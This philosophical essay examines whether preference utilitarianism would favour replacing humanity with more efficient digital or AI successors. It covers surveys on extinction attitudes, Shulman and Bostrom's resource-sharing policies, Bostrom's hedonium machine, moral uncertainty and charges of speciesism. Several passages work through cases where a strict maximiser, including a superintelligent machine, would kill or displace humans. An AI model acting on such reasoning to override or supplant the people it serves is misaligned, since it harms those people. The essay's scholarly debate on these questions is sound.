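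Suppose again that people gradually stop caring whether humanity continues. According to *Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons* (2020), a critical guide to the book, Parfit denies that someone's actual preferences should determine how well things would go for them in other circumstances. That suggests judging the last, contented generation by its own wishes, and by those wishes it loses nothing. Under the compromise, though, our present wish still counts when we decide whether to start that process.

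### Wishes about other people's lives

The wish for a human future is mostly a wish about other people, and some philosophers would not count such wishes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their preferences would count each swimmer's interest twice, once through the swimmer and once through the admirer, so people whom nobody admires would get less than equal consideration.

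Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He later followed Dworkin and excluded all external preferences.

Dworkin's objection to double counting applies well to a parent's wish that a child should live, since the child wants to live too. It also applies to the wish for later generations on the total view, which already counts those generations' satisfactions, so our wish gives them extra weight. It doesn't apply on the prior-existence view, because people who would be born only if we avoid replacement have no claims of their own and count only through our wish.

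In the example, excluding external preferences removes 3,000 of the 10,000 points against a sudden killing and all 1,000 points against a peaceful dying out. It removes almost nothing from the successors' side, because most of what they would gain from our resources is satisfaction in their own lives. So a preference utilitarian who follows Dworkin gives up the theory's distinctive objection to peaceful replacement.

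### Uninformed and biased wishes

Singer said in the National Humanities Center discussion that he had tried to defend a version of the theory based on informed preferences. If the successors could feel, that version would give no weight to a wish for humanity's survival that rests only on the belief that machines can't feel anything.

Singer admitted that people may refuse to accept the information, however hard we try to inform them, so that what we see as good for them differs from what they think is good. This difference would give anyone planning to replace humanity a dangerous amount of freedom. If billions of people asked for a human future, the planners could reply that those people would not want one if they understood. Nobody could easily check that claim, so planners should need strong evidence before they override what people say they want.

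People's wish for humanity to survive might withstand full information and rest on nothing but bias towards their own kind. Whether it does is a separate dispute, but such a bias would not give a preference utilitarian a reason to ignore the wish. R. G. Frey, a philosopher with utilitarian sympathies, asked Singer whether a rapist's desire counts alongside the victim's. Singer answered that at the most fundamental level all desires count, "horrible as it may sound", including the sadist's desire to torture. We rightly make torture a crime because victims suffer far more from it than sadists would from going without, and once it is a crime we give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions.

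If preference utilitarianism counts even a sadist's desire at the fundamental level, it also counts a biased wish for humanity to survive. So calling the fear of replacement a prejudice does not by itself show that the theory should give it less weight.

Singer's answer allows a society to discourage a desire that causes great harm. If attachment to humanity led people to enslave or destroy successors who already existed, a preference utilitarian might want to discourage it as we discourage cruelty. That would be much harder to justify if people only wanted humans to go on living alongside them.

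### Frey's objection

Frey also saw a danger in counting all desires by number and strength. He imagined that millions of people come to want you dead intensely, or want your future self to suffer torment in camps they have built for the purpose. It seems implausible that your desire to live outweighs all of theirs. If it doesn't, the theory permits killing you, even without the assumption that anyone could replace you. Frey didn't think heavily discounting the hostile desires would match what most people believe, since they give a rapist's desire no weight at all.

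Singer's reply about torture doesn't address these numbers. He compares the victims' suffering with that of frustrated sadists, and enough sadists could reverse the comparison. He also measures both sides by suffering, although preference utilitarianism is supposed to count desires.

A large population of successors would make Frey's case much worse. Killing the 100 humans in the example thwarts wishes worth 10,000 points. If 1,000 successors each want humans gone with a strength of 11 points, their wishes total 11,000 and outweigh ours. With a million successors, each wish need only be slightly stronger than a hundredth of a point. A hundredth of a point is one five-thousandth of the satisfaction in a single successor's life, and a wish that weak might be only a faint distaste for knowing that we exist.

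The humans needn't be using anything the successors want, and could be living quietly on one island. The debit view and the prior-existence view don't help them either, because both count the preferences of successors who already exist.

The same arithmetic can also favor keeping humanity. If each of the million successors slightly wants humanity to survive, perhaps out of gratitude or curiosity, their wishes could together count for more than our own. Suppose that 900 successors share the world with 10 humans, who use resources that could support another 100 successors. On the total view and the credit view, using those resources for the humans yields 500 points a century instead of 5,000. Keeping us makes up for that 4,500-point loss and adds to the total if each of the 900 gets more than 5 points of satisfaction a century from our being there.

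But in either case our survival depends on what the successors want, which a designer may have chosen. Someone could try to get rid of humanity by building a million minds that mildly dislike us, or try to save it by building two million that like us.

Excluding all external preferences would prevent this, but it would also exclude our own wish for a human future. Harsanyi's earlier rule looks more promising, because it excludes malicious wishes and keeps benevolent ones. It would exclude the hostile wishes of successors who hate us, but not the wishes of successors who bear us no ill will and want the whole Earth to be wilderness, as some humans do. The rule might also exclude part of our own wish, if people want a human future partly because they want the successors not to have one. So a preference utilitarian who relies on the wish for humanity's survival remains partly exposed to Frey's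 objection.

### How bad people think extinction would be

None of this matters much if few people care whether humanity survives. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber report that 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. They then used a version of Parfit's comparison to test whether people find it uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers took the latter answer to mean that a participant found extinction uniquely bad.

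Other participants saw changed versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a note reminding participants of the long-term consequences. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, who saw only two versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

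| | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The answers in the unprompted version give a rough idea of how much people mind the end of humanity, apart from the deaths. Let *D* be the badness of everyone's death and *E* the additional badness of there being no more humans, and suppose that the badness of deaths rises in proportion to the number killed. The first difference is then 0.8*D* and the second is 0.2*D* + *E*, so the second is greater only if *E* is more than 0.6*D*. About four in five members of the public therefore gave an answer implying that the end of humanity adds less than 60 per cent to the badness of the deaths. The example gives 1,000 points to humanity's future and 9,000 to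 people's wishes about their own and their families' lives, so it adds about 11 per cent, well below that limit.

These judgements of badness don't measure how strongly people want humanity to survive, though, since a person can think an outcome terrible but seldom think about it. The answers also change with what people have in mind, which matters if only informed wishes count. Reminding people of the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and people who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find it so. This suggests that reflection might strengthen the wish for humanity to survive, at least when the alternative is an empty world.

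The utopian version's implications for replacement are less clear. Participants read that if everyone died, human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Nobody asked them to imagine successors who preserved that culture and enjoyed the wonderful future. Some participants may have wanted someone to live in utopia, in which case successors would do, but others may have wanted humans in particular to live there.

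In newer surveys for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans in 2022, 251 Americans in 2024 and 143 people in China in 2023 whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and 6.5 to 9 per cent said good. The most common reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Successors who continued our science and art might satisfy people who care mainly about progress, so replacement might not thwart the wishes of everyone who dislikes extinction.

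People don't seem to give the wish much priority. When the 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But someone with a strong wish to prevent extinction could still rank it low if they thought extinction was unlikely or hard to prevent. Suppose they mind extinction 100 times as much as bad healthcare, put its chance at 5 per cent, and think more spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, to 4.95 per cent. The expected gain is 100 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05. If the same money would make healthcare a tenth better, the gain is 0.1, so they should choose healthcare.

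Coleman and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans in which some first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it society's top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but had no effect on how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. It is therefore hard to infer a settled strength of preference from either answer.

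### Attitudes to replacement by AI

Surveys about AI are more relevant, but they mostly measure what people fear and what they think is likely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Participants rated reasons not to develop such AI, and human replacement and extinction were among the most popular. The published summary gives no percentages for these reasons. Also, someone who fears that AI will replace humans may be imagining hostile machines or lost jobs rather than happier successors.

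The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline overstates this result, because a voter who puts rent and healthcare first may still care a great deal about extinction, and may doubt that a vote can do anything about it. Attention can also change quickly. Three months after the poll, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. People's preferences may have changed much less than their attention to them.

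Experts who publicly debate existential risk seldom seem to disagree about whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both treated extinction as unacceptable. But guests often left their value judgements unspoken, so the models had to infer them.

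Some people who work on AI accept replacement, an attitude that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calls successionism. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. According to AI Frontiers, he also estimates that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 per cent because it will be morally superior.

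These are one person's estimates, not survey results. Critch bases the 2024 figures on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample and may have been more willing than most to discuss such views with him. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer, has a similar impression. He says in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that few people hold the belief but that they occupy "stations of great influence".

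Even if Critch is right, AI developers may not be very unusual. Coleman and colleagues found that between 6.5 and 9 per cent of the ordinary people they questioned said that extinction would be good, although these people may not be willing to cause it. A preference utilitarian also counts the wishes of people who want replacement, but only in proportion to their number and the strength of their wishes. Suppose that of the 100 humans in the example, 66 want humanity to continue, 7 want it to end and 27 don't mind, and that each wish has a strength of 10 points. The net weight in favour of survival is then 590 points instead of 1,000. The net weight could even be negative if the 66 cared very little and the 7 cared passionately. No survey has yet measured the strength of these wishes well enough to rule that out.

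## Whether more efficient successors would require human extinction

In the original example, the humans use all 1,000 units of resources, so the successors can have them only if the humans are gone. But beings that use resources better than we do may not need all of them. One commenter in the discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* liked the idea of building a machine that flourishes as much as possible, but thought there must be a way to do it without wiping out humanity.

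### How a digital mind might get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They list nine ways a digital mind might do this.

| Path | Why each unit of resources might go further |
|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Anyone with spare hardware can copy a fully developed mind |
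| Cost of living | Digital minds don't fall ill, and virtual goods cost less than houses and cars |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year |
| Hedonic skew | Designers could remove boredom and most pain, so that more of life is pleasant |
| Hedonic range | Some minds might feel pleasures too intense for any human brain |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind might want only things that are trivially easy to provide |
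| Preference strength | A mind might want things more strongly than any human does |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Digital minds might have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements |
| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than ours might turn resources into well-being more efficiently |

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They also suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. A designer of digital minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. Finally, they consider the size of minds. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger,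 the most efficient population would be a vast number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant minds would be best, so it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were ideal.

For a preference utilitarian, more intense pleasure counts only if the minds want it. Easily satisfied preferences raise the problem of the Moon-watchers, and it is hard to find a common unit for comparing the strength of preferences in different minds. The case for more efficient successors is better if they can be copied and need few resources to live, because this would increase the number of satisfied preferences even if each mind were no better off than a human.

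*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse individuals with populations. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources better than any human, but then count the likely number of digital minds as a reason to expect super-beneficiaries. The difference matters in practice because a huge population comes about only if somebody allows the copying. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict it. They think similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable. On the total view, however, preventing satisfied lives counts against such limits.

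### What a small human share would cost

If super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism implies, according to Shulman and Bostrom, that we should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They don't recommend this. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get all the resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

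"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently: (A) everything goes to humans, (B) everything goes to the digital minds, or (C) the digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, C may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would far exceed what humanity has today.

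The first figure assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. The second is a guess about how much people would need. If every tenfold increase in our wealth improved our future by the same amount, cutting our share to a ten-thousandth would lose us four of those improvements. We would then keep 90 per cent of the benefit only if policy A gave us at least forty, making us 10⁴⁰ times as wealthy as we are now. But if a few tenfold increases gave us nearly everything we wanted, a tiny share would be enough.

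To see how much of the case for extinction remains in a larger example, suppose there are 1,000,000 units of resources per century and the same 100 humans use 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent.

| First century | Coexistence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 0 |
| Successors | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Human satisfaction | 5,000 | 0 |
| Successors' satisfaction | 49,950,000 | 50,000,000 |
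| Thwarted preferences | 0 | −10,000 |
| Total | 49,955,000 | 49,990,000 |

Replacement still scores higher, but only by 35,000 points, or 0.07 per cent. The successors can have 999,000 units without anyone dying, so extinction would give them only the last 1,000. Those units would add 45,000 points over the century, so killing the humans would stop being worthwhile if it thwarted preferences worth more than 450 points per person, rather than the assumed 100.

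That threshold is for one century, and the gain from replacing humans recurs every century. The humans could also free the last 1,000 units without being killed, by living out the century without having children. The successors would then get those units only a century later than if they had killed the humans. So if people's wishes about their own and their families' lives are worth more than 450 points per person, a strict maximiser would let them live out their lives. Keeping humanity going after that is harder to justify. Each further century would mean forgoing another 45,000 points, so the wish for a human future would have to be worth another 450 points per person for every extra century.

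The successors' wishes could make up the difference much more easily. If each of the 999,000 successors got just over 0.045 points of satisfaction a century from having humans around, coexistence would be better in every century. That amount is less than a thousandth of what each successor gets from its own life.

Someone might instead require an outcome only to be good enough, rather than the best. Coexistence would surely qualify, but replacement would too, so this view permits a human reserve without requiring one. In a rich world, it also permits terrible acts. If any total within 0.2 per cent of the best were acceptable, it would be permissible to kill all 100 humans for fun and leave their share unused.

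### Bostrom's galaxy

Bostrom had proposed a much smaller share in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Häggström (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines a machine that does whatever is objectively right, and supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. The machine might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

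Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, which would leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. The reserve would be about one part in a hundred billion, ten million times smaller than the human share in policy C. He admits that preferring this means not always putting moral permissibility first, but he thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

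Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, shares Bostrom's preference for reserving the Milky Way for humanity, but denies that it is consistent with giving morality great weight. He argues that the decision should depend on what happens in the Milky Way, since the other galaxies would be the same either way. Reserving it might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there when 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have done so. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, this would be far worse than all the wrongs ever committed on Earth. Häggström compares excusing the loss because the Milky Way is a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

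He seems right about what strict maximising implies. The 0.07 per cent loss in the example is 35,000 points, as much as 700 successors get from their lives. With a thousand times the resources, the loss would be about a thousand times smaller as a percentage, but it would still be 35,000 points. So a preference utilitarian who wants to keep a reserve needs a better reason than its small size.

Someone would also have to be able to impose the reserve. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) considers the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the true morality and act on it. If that morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, building such a machine would doom us. We could choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe only if we could decide what the machine valued.

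### Uncertainty about which theory is right

A better reason for a reserve is that the total view might be wrong. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in total preference utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a theory on which humanity's survival matters most. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for Shulman and Bostrom's policies under each theory, ignoring the small value policy A has under the first.

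| | A: all to humans | B: all to successors | C: 0.01% to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total preference utilitarianism | 0 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Humanity's survival matters most | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Average, weighted by confidence | 40 | 60 | 96 |

Policy C wins easily. Philosophers call this method maximising expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that there is no agreed way to put different theories on one scale, and that a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the result even if we hardly believe it. Both problems affect the reserve. The scores above assume that the two theories have equal stakes, but a utilitarian may say that the successors' welfare matters vastly more than anything in the other theory. If we multiply the utilitarian scores by 10,000, the gap of 0.01 between B and C becomes 100, so policy B wins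 and humans get nothing.

Newberry and Ord propose a "moral parliament" instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate as if a lottery weighted by their votes would decide the outcome. In this case, 60 delegates favour B and 40 favour A. Without a deal, the utilitarians expect a score of 60 and the others expect 40. Both groups do much better by agreeing on C. Higher stakes under a theory don't give it more delegates.

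One fault of the parliament is that it can choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, find that a similar method is somewhat less likely to let improbable theories dominate, but tentatively conclude that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall.

So uncertainty gives us a good, though not conclusive, reason to leave humans something. It affects how people who aren't sure of preference utilitarianism should act, but doesn't change what the theory implies.

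*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) suggests, with decreasing confidence, that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life, that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, and that present-day humanity as a whole should perhaps control at least 10 per cent of them. If eight billion people each had a quadrillionth, together they would hold only 0.0008 per cent, less than a tenth of the human share in policy C.

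### If there is no room for both

Hendrycks objects that utilitarians forced to choose would put AIs ahead of humans, and setting aside a reserve for humans doesn't answer this objection. He argues in AI Frontiers that utilitarians may have to choose, because nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee both human survival and almost the greatest possible well-being.

The example supports him. Suppose killing thwarts preferences worth 1,000 points per person, so that coexistence has the higher total. Suppose also that the successors' world has a 99 per cent chance of arising if humans keep their reserve, and a 99.2 per cent chance if somebody kills them first. The expected total is about 49.46 million points with the reserve and 49.5 million without it. A strict maximiser would therefore kill humanity to raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

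But someone can choose the successors without ranking humans last. If a million successors already exist and only one group can survive, an impartial person might save the million for the same reason they would save a million humans over a hundred successors. The choice is much more disturbing if the successors don't exist yet, because people would die to make room for beings who would otherwise never exist.

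Even a reserve that everyone accepts at first might not last. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income that digital minds can claim too. If everyone got the same amount, the payments could fall below what a human needs to live. If the money went where it did the most good, it would go to digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for a year. Digital minds could also outvote humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They worry that engineering someone's wishes this way may be wrong, but reply that programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway.

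If such minds liked having humans around, satisfying that preference could also add the 0.045 points per mind that make coexistence the better outcome under preference utilitarianism. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, is more cautious. He thinks we have a reason, at least as humans, not to create beings whose claims might override ours.

### Different ways of going extinct

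The verdict on extinction also depends on how it happens. The table compares four ways it could happen with a future in which humanity continues alone. The comparisons combine hedonism with the total view and assume that the successors don't exist yet.

| | Credit view | Debit view | Prior-existence view | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover | Better if the successors' gains outweigh the deaths and suffering | Worse, unless much lower frustration eventually makes up for the killing | Much worse | Better if the successors' pleasure outweighs the suffering and the lost human pleasure |
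| Painless killing | Better, with less harm to outweigh | Worse, with the same exception | Worse | Better if the successors feel more pleasure than humans would have |
| Voluntary childlessness | Better if the gains outweigh any thwarted wish for a human future | Better if total frustration falls enough, and better still without successors | Worse only if existing people lose more than they gain | Better if the successors' extra pleasure outweighs any distress in the last generation |
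| Gradual merging | Better, with no deaths to outweigh if people survive the change | Better if total frustration falls | Better if the people who merge benefit | Better if the merged beings feel more pleasure |

A violent takeover might cause more suffering than you would expect from the number of deaths. Torres points out that people could no longer truthfully console one another, as they do in hard times, by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and that knowing everyone was about to die could cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't. Both hedonists and preference utilitarians would count that despair as a harm.

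The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity died out, but only through people no longer having children, not through killing. Even so, he worries that the last generation might live so miserably that it could be justified to create some more people so that the population shrinks gradually. Successors who looked after the last humans in old age might remove that reason for creating more people.

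Extinction through childlessness may also go against some people's wishes. Torres notes that humanity could die out even if some people kept having children, because a very small population has too little genetic diversity to last. Estimates of the minimum viable population range from 150 to 40,000 people. Those who still wanted descendants would then lose their human future because of other people's choices, and a preference utilitarian would have to count that loss.

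Gradual merging might avoid most of these harms. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an accurate computer emulation of someone's brain could be conscious, and that the person could survive as the emulation, much as people survive a coma. Suppose the 100 humans in the larger example become emulations that need one unit each instead of ten. That frees 900 units for 900 more successors, and the total reaches 50,000,000 points without any killing, 10,000 more than replacement. Even if merging thwarted everyone's wish for a biological human future, at 10 points each, it would still come out 9,000 points ahead, so a strict maximiser would have no reason to kill anyone.

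The people who merged might also gain a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom note that faster hardware could give an existing digital mind many more years of experience. That benefit can count under the prior-existence view, although creating new minds carries no weight.

But this assumes that the person survives. If an emulation is a new person who merely remembers the old one's life, merging painlessly kills the old person and then replaces them. People who believe that would have good reason to refuse, and they would still need somewhere to live.

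## Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

Someone might object to replacement even if the successors were conscious, peaceful and better off than we are. People who would welcome such successors often call this objection a prejudice.

### The charge

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" to draw a parallel with racism, and Singer took it up in his book *Animal Liberation*. A speciesist gives the interests of one species more weight than the equal interests of others because of species membership. Singer argued that the same pain matters equally whether a pig or a person feels it. Supporters of replacement apply this principle to humans, arguing that species is also morally irrelevant when superior beings displace us.

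Shiller finds "something selfish" in the fear that smarter machines will end our species, and sees no "weighty justification" for wanting humans always to be around. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett calls the opposing view "human species preservationism" and finds it uncompelling. On that view, the survival of the human species matters most, whatever impartial utilitarianism implies. In 2024 he added, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett 2020), that privileging human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial perspective. JKM (2026) makes a similar complaint about effective altruists who focus on the far future in *Longtermist EA’s Hidden Human Bias*.

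The best-known version of the charge comes from a private argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he told Page about his worries over AI, and that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. The physicist Max Tegmark witnessed the argument, and his 2017 book *Life 3.0* also describes Page using the word. The date is less certain. Musk placed the conversation in 2015, but Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* cites a biography by Walter Isaacson that describes a heated argument about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013.

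Barnett's most detailed version is in *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025). He argues that the usual case for slowing AI down rests on an "implicit speciesist assumption", because AIs might go on to build a great civilisation without us. One commenter replied that saying an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours is a very strong claim, and that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubts about it speciesism.

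The commenter seems right, because someone who doubts that machines can feel anything is making a claim about machines, not discounting interests they admit are equal. Barnett acknowledges that people often give this reason in conversation, but he has found few effective altruists who defend it in print. That is weak evidence that their real reason is something else.

### Fear, attachment and a claim about value

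In Isaacson's story, Musk replied that he liked humanity. Someone can like humanity without believing that humans matter more than other beings. People who allege speciesism tend to conflate three attitudes that could lead someone to object to replacement. The person may fear for their own life and their family's. They may be partial to humans without expecting everyone to share that loyalty. Or they may believe that human interests outweigh the equal interests of other beings, so that even an impartial judge should favour us.

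In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines that aliens plan to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He then asks whether Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out would have been racist, and thinks this would be a very strange use of the word. The comparison shows that resisting one's own destruction isn't bigotry. But a Native American who thought an English child's pain mattered less than equal pain in their own child would be making the mistake Singer objects to.

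Even biased wishes count under preference utilitarianism, as Singer's remarks about sadists imply. Just as a parent who votes to keep a local school open isn't claiming to have two votes, people who want to live, or who want humanity to continue, aren't claiming that anyone else's wishes count for less. Only someone who says that human interests weigh more is claiming that, and under the theory this is an error about value.

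If the successors' satisfactions outweigh everything that humans want, preference utilitarianism still implies that people should give way to them. But someone who resists is rejecting that conclusion without having made a mistake in weighing the preferences.

Claiming that humans matter more isn't a very effective way to resist replacement either. In the original example, the successors get ten times as much satisfaction as humans from the same resources. Suppose we multiply every human interest, including the wish to go on living, by *k*. Over ten centuries, keeping humanity yields 50,000*k* points and replacing it yields 500,000 − 10,000*k*, so replacement is better unless *k* is more than about 8.3. Someone who gave human interests five times their proper weight would be badly biased by Singer's standard and would still have to favour replacement.

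People can also object to replacement without making that claim. Suppose the successors were other humans, whose diet let ten of them live on what one of us uses. Nearly everyone would still object to killing 100 people to make room for them, and their objection can't be based on species.

Peaceful replacement is a better test. Most people accept that other humans will take their place when they die, but many would mind if equally contented machines did. They may think humans matter more, but they may also be partial to humans, doubt that the machines are conscious, or believe that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

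### Williams's defence

Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) sets out Williams's argument and defends it against critics.

Williams begins by denying that the universe has a point of view. If it had one, we could ask whether humans are important to it, and people who favour humans might be flattering themselves. Since it doesn't, humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They are important to us, which isn't surprising, because our ethics comes from us.

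A critic will ask what about humans justifies special concern. We could cite language, culture and reason, but Williams asks why these are better than the amazing things that insects do. If they are simply better, we are again imagining that our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe". If they are better because we value them, then we value human beings too, and citing these abilities adds no firmer foundation. So "it's a human being" can be a reason without any further property to support it, and appeals to rationality or sentience have no better support.

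Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an observer who takes in everyone's experiences equally. Williams doubts they have imagined this seriously. He thinks someone who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet, and that we couldn't stay sane if we cared equally about all suffering. We can extend our sympathies to animals, but this is a human tendency, as the word "humane" suggests.

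Williams also distinguishes favouring humans from racism. Racists tend either to discriminate without giving reasons or to offer rationalisations, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans say openly that they do so because humans are human, as when they campaign for human rights. He adds that oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves, which animals will never do.

He then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps removed us. Williams suspects that people who care only about properties such as rationality might have to collaborate with the aliens, because they couldn't be sure that they weren't resisting out of another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the remaining question is which side one is on. He compares humans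 who resist to a people defending its culture against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. He recognises that such loyalty often goes with lies and violence, but it is an ethical idea we already have, and he thinks loyalty to one's species is of the same kind.

One part of this defence is much weaker against successors than against animals, because machines or aliens could speak for themselves and ask us to justify our preference for humans.

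Williams's defence also doesn't imply that a human future would be better. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025) reports Shelly Kagan's distinction between relative and absolute speciesism. Relative speciesism is the view that we should give humans more weight because they are our species, while absolute speciesism is the view that everyone should give humans more weight because humans have a higher moral status. Williams's position resembles the relative kind, which gives the aliens just as much reason to side with one another. It can therefore justify a human in resisting the aliens without giving a neutral party a reason to favour either side.

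### Singer, Savulescu and the answers to them

Singer replied that Williams's reasoning would excuse loyalty to a race as easily as loyalty to a species. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge could ever find removing humanity to be the only option. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he wrote, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He later gave Cowen much the same answer.

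Williams compared loyalty to humans with ethnic loyalty, so he needs a way to tell good loyalties from bad ones. The philosopher Ned Hettinger raises this problem in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, where he asks why partiality to humans should need no justification when other departures from equal treatment do.

In his memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan writes that a special relationship strengthens our reasons to help and protect someone but doesn't weaken our reasons not to harm outsiders. I have more reason to protect my own child than a stranger's, but no less reason not to kill the stranger's child. McMahan adds that shared species, like shared race, is one of the weakest such relationships.

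McMahan was criticising Williams's attitude to eating meat, where humans do the harm. If aliens invade, they do the harm, so humans need only a reason to protect one another. Under McMahan's distinction, then, humans may resist an attack but may not destroy peaceful successors. But if membership of the same species is as weak a relationship as he claims, it may not justify choosing a human future over a far better one.

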